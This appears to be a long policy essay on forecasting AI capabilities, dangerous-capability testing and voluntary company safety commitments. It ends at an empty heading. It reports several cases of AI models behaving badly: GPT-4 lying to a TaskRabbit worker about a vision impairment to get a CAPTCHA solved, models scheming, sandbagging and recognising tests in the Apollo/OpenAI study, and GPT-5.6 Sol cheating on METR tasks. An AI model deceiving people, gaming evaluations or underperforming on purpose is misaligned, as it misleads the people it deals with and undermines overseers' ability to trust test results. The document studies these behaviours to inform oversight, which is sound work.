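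Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later showed that turning a model's probabilities into a test score makes its performance harder to predict from compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* covers five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers first measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a set of school science questions, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, as a multiple-choice test does, that share fell to about 40 percent. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong marks weakened the relationship further.

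Scores on multiple-choice tests were hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose that a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 30 to 40 percent, but raises that of a tempting wrong option from 20 to 45 percent. The model now fails the question, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than before. To forecast the score, a developer also has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the scaling law for loss does not cover. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, is smoother and had made some of the jumps vanish in 2023, but it was scarcely easier to predict.

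All of this concerns multiple-choice questions, but regulators worried about agents need forecasts of how well models will do open-ended tasks with many steps.

### Small errors in long tasks

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly an agent can improve. If it completes each step of a task with probability p, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. To find the length of task that it finishes half the time, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms:

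n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success at each step | Length of task completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | about 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps | 90% |

Each time an agent's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can complete tasks about ten times as long. An improvement in accuracy from 90 to 99 percent would look like ordinary progress on a test of single steps, but it would raise the agent's success rate on a hundred-step task from almost zero to more than a third.

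The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next, and that the agent can never recover from an error. None of these assumptions is quite true. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so it can complete much longer tasks than the formula predicts. But if one step is entirely beyond the model, the agent will fail however reliable it is at the other 99. The calculation therefore cannot forecast what a particular agent will do, but it shows why a developer who knows an agent's success rate on short tasks can be badly wrong about long ones. It also shows why METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they complete.

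It also shows how much testing a forecast would need. On a test of a hundred single-step questions, a model with a true success rate of 99.9 percent gets a perfect score about 90 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 99 percent still does so more than a third of the time. A developer who sees a perfect score therefore cannot tell with any confidence whether the agent's limit is near 69 steps or near 693.

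### Gains after training

So far the model has stayed fixed once training ends. In practice, people keep finding ways to get more out of it. Anderljung and colleagues list five kinds of technique that were known by mid-2023:

- Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data for a particular task. Their example is a model trained on labelled propaganda so that it can detect more.
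- Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells the model to work through a problem step by step.
- Tools such as a calculator or a search engine.
- Automated prompt engineering, in which a language model writes and tries out many instructions to find the one that works best.
- Programs that build a model into more complex software, as the LangChain framework does.

Step-by-step prompting makes forecasting especially difficult because it requires no new weights, equipment or technical skill. A user can simply add "Let's think step by step" to a question. Users discovered techniques like this after developers had released the models, and some of the abilities they found exceeded the developers' expectations. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in February 2023 that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of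 a model's abilities. This is a reasonable way to learn what a chatbot can do, but it doesn't work for a model that stays inside the company, and it risks giving people help with making a weapon before the developer knows the model can provide it.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such gains on a single scale, by estimating how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without a given technique. If an enhanced model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20.

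| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
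| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Same |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues estimated them from other people's published results, without running new experiments, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains were also limited to particular kinds of task, as when access to a calculator helps a model with sums, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

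The costs are the more important finding for oversight. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so 1 percent would be $500,000 and 0.01 percent would be $5,000. Many people could afford to improve a frontier model at those prices if they had access to it. METR (2024) proposed that evaluators leave a safety margin for later gains, because a thief who has the weights can keep improving the model after the developer has finished testing it.

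Later measurements confirm that a model's score depends heavily on how much effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved 33 percent of them with low effort and 62.2 percent with high effort. A developer who correctly forecast the lower score would still have missed nearly half of what the model could do.

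By 2026, AI agents could carry out some of the enhancement themselves. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested whether agents could turn basic models, fresh from pre-training, into useful ones. On a test of function calling, the skill a model needs to operate tools and so to serve as the basis for an agent, the basic models scored 1.5 percent. After an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained them further, they scored 75.9 percent. The agents did much worse on other tests. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, almost all the models they trained scored below random chance.

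Some evidence suggests that scaffolds have become less important. METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI, using one model from each company, and found that the specialised scaffolds did no better. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) likewise finds that elaborate hand-built structure helps strong agents little and often makes them worse. It hypothesises that companies now train their models directly in the kind of loop that a scaffold used to supply, so the models have learned to plan and recover from errors themselves.

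If so, outsiders will get fewer unexpected gains from a clever scaffold. That would help a developer test a finished model, but it wouldn't help them forecast its abilities before training, because the gain would have moved into a later stage of the company's own work, which the scaling law for loss does not describe either.

### The record of forecasters

People outside the companies have also tried to predict progress, but the forecasts cited in 2023 were too low. Anderljung and colleagues quote the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who had organised forecasts of benchmark scores and found progress "significantly faster than forecasters expected". On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, two DeepMind models beat the forecasts, and GPT-4 then beat those models, also well ahead of the predicted date. Steinhardt added that the forecasters had expected faster progress than he had, and he thought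 the typical machine-learning researcher expected even slower progress than he did.

The bias seemed to have persisted three years later. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and from "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

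This evidence is limited. Benchmark scores can improve faster than practical usefulness, and most of these forecasters did not have a developer's access to unreleased models. Knowing that forecasters tend to expect too little also does not tell a regulator which ability will arrive early. But it does weaken the case for replacing the developer's forecast with the median opinion of outside experts, since on this record the regulator would probably prepare for too weak a model.

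### Rules that rely on the developer's expectation

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no rigorous way to determine reliably, before training, whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. A duty limited to foreseeable risks, like the one in the European Parliament's draft, is therefore weakest where the danger is greatest. It also gives developers a reason to predict few risks, since doing so brings lighter duties and an inspector would struggle to prove that a company had expected more.

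Forecasts are still useful. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers experiment on small versions of a model before training the large one, and test more often during training if the results are worrying. They also wanted rules to cover the whole next generation of models. Under such rules, a developer that expects nothing alarming still has to check. This places some of the burden on developers of harmless models, so they wanted clear exemptions for models too small to be a plausible threat.

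Developers could also fix a written forecast before a training run begins, and stop to test the model further if it does much better than predicted on an important task, since that would show they understand it less well than they thought. They should also test a model again before giving it new tools or a new scaffold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that introducing a new elicitation method within a laboratory is a deliberate choice, so the company knows in advance when retesting is needed.

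## Tests for dangerous and autonomous capabilities

A developer that cannot predict a model's abilities can still test for them once the model exists. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm. Such evaluations were new in 2023. The best-documented evaluation of autonomy took place before the release of GPT-4, and only because OpenAI chose to have it done.

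### The autonomy test of GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a California nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and spread without human help. OpenAI describes the test in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

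OpenAI had a theoretical reason to worry that a capable agent might seek money, computing power and continued operation whatever its users had asked for, because these are useful for almost any objective.

ARC broke the question into smaller tasks, such as installing a language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans and hiring people online for simple jobs. In one task, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason in writing, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

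The versions of GPT-4 that ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of spreading by itself.

ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the version that OpenAI released to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could process more text at once and was better at solving some problems, both areas where weaknesses had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

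ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, then tested the released model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, reports tests of four agents on 12 tasks. Three of the agents were built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The team chose tasks easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that could replicate should have completed most or all of them. The four completed only the easiest tasks, and the team concluded that the agents were far from the danger threshold.

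The released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version that ARC, an outside tester, had examined before release. OpenAI had trained it further to be more helpful and less harmful, and Kinniment and colleagues think this training may also have made it a better agent. The released version was still too weak to replicate itself, but nobody outside OpenAI had checked that beforehand.

No law required ARC's test of GPT-4. OpenAI invited ARC as one of its outside testers, who included more than 50 experts, and decided what access ARC would have. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting the experts that month, so a bad result could not have stopped the training run. A bad result could have led OpenAI to delay the release or restrict its staff's use of the model, but ARC could not have ordered either, and no government agency took part in the decision.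 The system card's account of the test does not specify a result that would have delayed the release.

### The decisions that tests should inform

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed a system in which test results would determine what a developer does next. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They defined extreme risks as risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

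"Model evaluation for extreme risks" distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to. Alignment evaluations check, for example, whether the model pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists shutdown. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, weapons acquisition, building new AI systems, and distinguishing a test from real use.

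One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but alignment is much harder to establish because the model has to behave well in every setting that matters, including ones nobody thought to test. For instance, a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down reveals little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Developers would then need good alignment results, among other conditions, before using such a model at all.

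The paper recommends evaluation at every stage of a model's life:

| Stage | What the developer evaluates | Decision that the results inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier models and small experimental ones | Whether to start the run, delay it or train a weaker model |
| During training | The unfinished model, at regular intervals | Whether to continue, pause or change the training method |
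| Before internal use | The model as staff would use it, for example as a coding assistant | Whether staff may use it |
| Before release | The finished model, with outside researchers and auditors | Whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards |
| After release | New uses, updates and tools | Whether to restrict or withdraw it |

ARC's test of GPT-4 belongs in the fourth row. OpenAI built automated tests to compare versions of the model during training, but these measured things like hate speech and advice on self-harm.

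A pause is expensive if a company has not planned for one. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to line up other work for the idle computers, and not to promise customers or investors a model by a certain date. They also thought that, once regulation had matured, a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator to go ahead with a risky training run. They were more tentative about internal use, which they wrote "could require" evaluation beforehand.

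According to the paper, testing has its own dangers. A set of questions about weapons can train a model as well as test it. A company that learns of a rival's strong results may rush its own product. Developers may also train a model, by accident or on purpose, to do well on the tests, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests, so the paper suggests that auditors keep some tests private.

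### What experts agreed on

Testing for dangerous capabilities had very wide support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023 about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) and others doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied (55.4 percent), 25 of whom worked at the labs.

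Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2 percent agreed with each statement, and 98 percent agreed that labs should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and commission audits by third parties. These are some of the statements that bear on oversight of research:

| AGI labs should ... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
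| Commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
| Treat internal use like external use, including a risk assessment beforehand | 1.0 |
| Notify a government body before deploying powerful models | 0.9 |

Respondents most strongly supported checks that a company would arrange for itself, and gave less support to notifying a government or restricting internal use. Lab staff were less supportive than other respondents of the measures that would burden a lab most. Their mean rating for pausing was 1.4, compared with 1.9 from everyone else. For notifying a government, it was 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics and 1.0 from civil society. With so few respondents, none of these differences was statistically significant.

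Across all the statements together, however, lab staff agreed significantly more, in the statistical sense, than academics or civil society did. The test pooled every rating of every statement, so a few enthusiastic people could account for much of the gap. The result is still useful evidence, because a company in 2023 could hardly claim that people in its own industry considered dangerous-capability tests unreasonable.

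The survey by Schuett and colleagues is poor evidence of what the companies would do. The respondents did not speak for their employers, and a researcher who favours a pause may have no say in whether there is one. The researchers also kept the statements abstract, which they suspect raised agreement. A person can strongly agree that a lab should pause at "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities and still find that no model ever meets the description. The survey did not ask when labs should adopt each practice, and the researchers say that their choice of experts was probably biased towards people they knew.

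On 5 May, the researchers held a workshop with 21 of the people they had invited. Individual participants mentioned obstacles including the incentive to race, the fear that cooperation between labs would breach competition law, and liability. If a lab tests for a danger and records what it finds, someone could use that record against it in court, so its lawyers may prefer that it not test unless it has a duty to.

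### Why a passed test is weak evidence

A model that breaks into a computer network during a test has shown that it can do so, but a failed attempt may reflect the limits of either the model or the test. The result depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training.

Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a model. They had built their agents from publicly known techniques with moderate effort, had not fine-tuned the models, and were confident that someone could greatly improve the agents' web browsing tool. The four agents also tried each task only once, for 48 attempts in total. An agent that could complete a task one time in five would fail a single attempt 80 percent of the time, even though a one-in-five success rate would be worrying for an ability like self-replication.

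Testing only at the end of training also means that staff may have used the model for months before it is tested. By then, the developer has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests, so the test gives little information about the underlying model, which a thief could recover from stolen weights with some further training. ARC's team overrode such refusals to measure ability. Kinniment and colleagues added that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation, by which they meant models with about 100 times the effective compute, unless developers also tested those models during training.

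By 2025 there was evidence that models can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) summarises a joint study with OpenAI of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to apply written rules against deception, then gave them 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

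This result is less impressive because the models also became more likely to write in their reasoning that they were being tested. For o3 the rate rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent of samples, and for o4-mini from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. Further experiments on o3 showed that such reasoning itself reduces covert actions, so the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized the test. OpenAI gives the same warning in its account of the work.

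The models' stated awareness of being tested is probably too rare to explain the whole improvement. In o3, it rose by about 2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by more than 12. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how often that happens.

The researchers also compared an early and a late version of a model from a training run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Explicit mentions of being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent. So teaching models about deception is not the only cause of the problem, which may grow as models improve.

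These models' covert behaviour included "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, so a regulator who relies on a low score for hacking needs to know that the score was not deliberate. Apollo Research does not claim that the models were dangerous schemers. They often misidentified the purpose of a test, sometimes misbehaved even when they identified it correctly, and showed no sign of pursuing long-term goals of their own.

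Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It proposes that third parties trace how the model came to behave as it does by examining earlier versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) accepts that "black-box" tests, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, give a useful preliminary assessment, but argues that evaluators looking for threats such as deception need to see inside the model. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in the autumn of 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo Research evaluates models for a living, so it has an interest in more evaluation, but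 the figures from 2025 came from a study that OpenAI took part in, and they reflected poorly on OpenAI.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

ARC's tests in 2023 showed which tasks agents could and could not do. METR now tries to express an agent's ability as one number. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It then calculates the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

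To find this point, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task.
- t is the time that the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 4 hours would complete one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and 16-hour tasks 20 percent of the time.

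The measure works best when the tasks range from easy to far too hard for the model. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures to estimate the horizon from and has to extrapolate the curve beyond its data. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, reached that ceiling and added another difficulty. It cheated, by breaking the rules of a task or exploiting loopholes in it. METR (2026) detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The horizon then depended on how METR scored the cheating, as the trade publication R&D World reported:

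| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the highest estimate also lies outside the range in which METR trusts its test. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

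METR's standard rule suits a company that wants to know how much useful work a model can do. It is less suited to measuring danger, because a model that cheats more often gets a lower score, even though finding loopholes is part of what makes an agent hard to control. The choice of rule would also matter for a law based on time horizons. If extra duties began at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under the standard rule but covered under either of the other two.

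### Outside testing in 2026

Outside testers now get better access than ARC had in 2023. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a second version described as "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published, because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI did not use this power to remove the most embarrassing finding, the record rate of cheating, but a regulator would still be reading a report that the company under test had cleared.

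METR continued its evaluations with developers into the autumn and published a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It has also begun to look at what happens inside the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that assessors analyse a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. These questions directly address internal use, which was the weakest point of oversight in 2023. To answer them, an assessor needs access to the company's records and staff as well as its model. METR describes its evaluations with developers partly as a way to pilot arrangements for outside testing.

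Governments have built testing bodies too. The United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both have tested frontier models before release, and in 2024 the US body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access. A government institute can employ people with security clearance and does not rely on the companies for income. However, neither body has a general legal power to demand a model for testing, so both need the companies to grant access.

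No law in the EU, the UK, the US or China appears to require that outsiders test a model before the developer's own staff use it. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but providers may do this themselves, and it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Act's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but does not require them to use any. The audit requirements that American states have considered mostly concern whether a company follows its own procedures, which an auditor can confirm without testing the model.

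If a company discovered in 2026 that its unreleased agent could break into well-defended networks, it would in most cases still decide for itself whether any outsider tested the agent before its engineers went on using it. It would also decide how to respond to the result, unless it had promised beforehand to stop.

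## Company commitments in place of law

In mid-2023, little beyond a frontier developer's own promises required it to stop work on a model that turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI had been making promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2018, and seven companies made joint promises at the White House on 21 July 2023. How well such promises work depends on whether they cover training and internal use, who can check that companies keep them, and what happens to a company that breaks them.

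### OpenAI's Charter and its plan for AGI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

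A company that kept this promise would give up its own competing research, whether or not it had released anything. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause also offered no protection if OpenAI was ahead of everyone and the dangerous model was its own.

In February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, the company set out its thinking in more detail. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* contains several ideas that went further than any law then in force:

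- AGI developers should submit to independent audits before they release new systems.
- At some point, they may need an independent review before they start to train a system.
- The most advanced projects may need to agree on a limit to how fast they increase training compute.
- Public standards should settle when a developer stops a training run, releases a model or withdraws it.
- Major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size.

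OpenAI said it thought these measures were important but did not commit to them. The only timetable it gave was a promise to discuss audits in more detail later that year. When GPT-4 came out, ARC had tested only earlier versions of the model, so OpenAI had only partly met even the first point.

OpenAI also described its own structure as a safeguard. A nonprofit governed the company and could override its commercial interests, and OpenAI had capped shareholders' returns to reduce its incentive to take catastrophic risks for profit. This structure let the nonprofit stop a project but gave outsiders no way to know whether a project should be stopped.

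In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles without the clause on helping a rival, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for one. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the promise still stood. OpenAI had never had to act on it.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the seven companies that signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. Three concern labels for AI-generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change. The other five relate to the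 oversight of research.

| Promise | Did it cover training and internal use? | Who outside the company could check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (having testers try to make a model do harm), partly by independent experts | No, the testing programme was for "major public releases" | The experts whom the company chose |
| Work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with companies and governments | Possibly, since the text did not tie it to release | Whoever received the information |
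| Protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff | Yes, once the weights existed | Nobody |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Hardly, because outsiders need access to find them | Anyone who reported a flaw |
| Publish reports on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests | No, only "significant" public releases | Readers, who had to trust the company's account |

The list of dangers to test for was good. It included whether a model could use tools, control physical systems, or copy itself, the last of which ARC had investigated in GPT-4. But a company could delay the tests by delaying a new agent's release, even while its own engineers used the agent.

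The promise about model weights applied before release. Companies would store the weights in a secure environment, give access only to staff whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. This addressed theft at that stage, which the research exemptions in the EU and China had left unaddressed. It did not limit what staff with legitimate access could have the model do.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful" than any already released, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. They therefore excluded every model then in public use, even if someone built a much more capable agent from it. The White House gave no measure of overall power, such as an amount of training compute. A company could train a model that was slightly weaker than GPT-4 at most tasks but far better at breaking into networks, and argue that the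 commitments didn't cover it. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead set the baseline at the most advanced model each company had produced, which made sense for companies behind the leaders.

The commitments also did not tie test results to release decisions. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments did not specify how red-teaming results would affect a release, whether senior managers had to see them, or whether outside experts would get the final version of a model. A company could find a serious danger, write it up, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

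One early result was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the announcement. Ee and O'Brien thought the commitments might prove valuable but were unsure whether they would help or hinder regulation, or how much force they would have without a law behind them.

### What could follow a breach

The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and appointed nobody to check compliance. The best legal argument for enforcement relied on consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has used this rule against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance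 forward* republished the White House commitments on the company's website, where customers could read them. If OpenAI then claimed that outside experts tested each major release when they did not, the FTC could sue, even though no law required the tests.

Consumer law applies most clearly to a specific claim of fact. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is almost impossible to break, and a company that openly withdraws a promise has not obviously deceived anyone. The FTC would also have to learn of the breach and show that the false claim mattered to customers, which is harder when the promise concerns an unreleased model. Even if the FTC won, a first case of this kind usually ends in an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company violates the order. Consumer law could therefore discourage a company from lying about its products, but it was poorly suited to supervising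 the company's research.

### How well the companies kept their word

The fullest check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

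OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 76.7 percent. Apple scored 13.3 percent, and the average was about 53 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. The indicators closest to the oversight of research varied enormously:

| What the researchers looked for | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
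|---|---|
| Reports on what the model can do | 16 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| A forum that in fact shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-teaming that covers every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

The companies did best on the commitments that took the least effort. All 16 got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Describing a model's abilities was also easy, since any company that sells a model wants to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the points for testing every named risk and for sharing non-public information with the government.

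Of the eight commitments, securing model weights had the lowest average score across companies. Wang and colleagues report that average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two thirds, so the average could not have exceeded 21 percent.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Only the commitment on public reports obliged companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and some of the signatories mostly do not develop models. The researchers also gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company's other actions conflicted with it. The scores do not measure the effect of the commitments, because a company that scored well might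 have done the same without them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months.

### Anthropic's if-then policy

The White House commitments told companies to test but not when to stop. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published a policy meant to supply the missing rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how dangerous their abilities are. It works in four steps:

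1. Anthropic defines a capability threshold for the next level. The 2023 policy set the threshold for the third level at a model that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of autonomy.
2. It tests for those abilities while training is still under way, at least each time the effective compute has grown fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.
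3. It prepares the safeguards that the next level requires. Some protect the weights and contain the model inside the company, and others prevent misuse after release.
4. If the model is about to reach the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic pauses training, delays release, or both.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. The commitment applied "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level.

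The policy covered the stages that the White House commitments had left out. One of its examples of danger was a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use", and its containment measures determined when Anthropic could start or continue a training run. For the higher levels, Anthropic might also have to show that red-teamers had failed to draw catastrophic behaviour out of a model, which the policy contrasted with merely promising to do red-teaming.

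Suppose a half-trained model could copy itself to other computers. Under the White House commitments, the company did not have to test for this until it planned a major public release. Under Anthropic's policy, staff should have found the ability during training, and if it crossed the threshold, they would have had to contain the model before training it further. The policy did not require anyone to predict the ability in advance, but it relied on tests good enough to detect it.

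Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could rewrite the policy at any time. It appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the process, as *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes, but that officer was an employee. Anthropic hoped that other frontier developers would adopt such policies, and similar frameworks became the core of the safety commitments that companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

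### The end of the pause pledge

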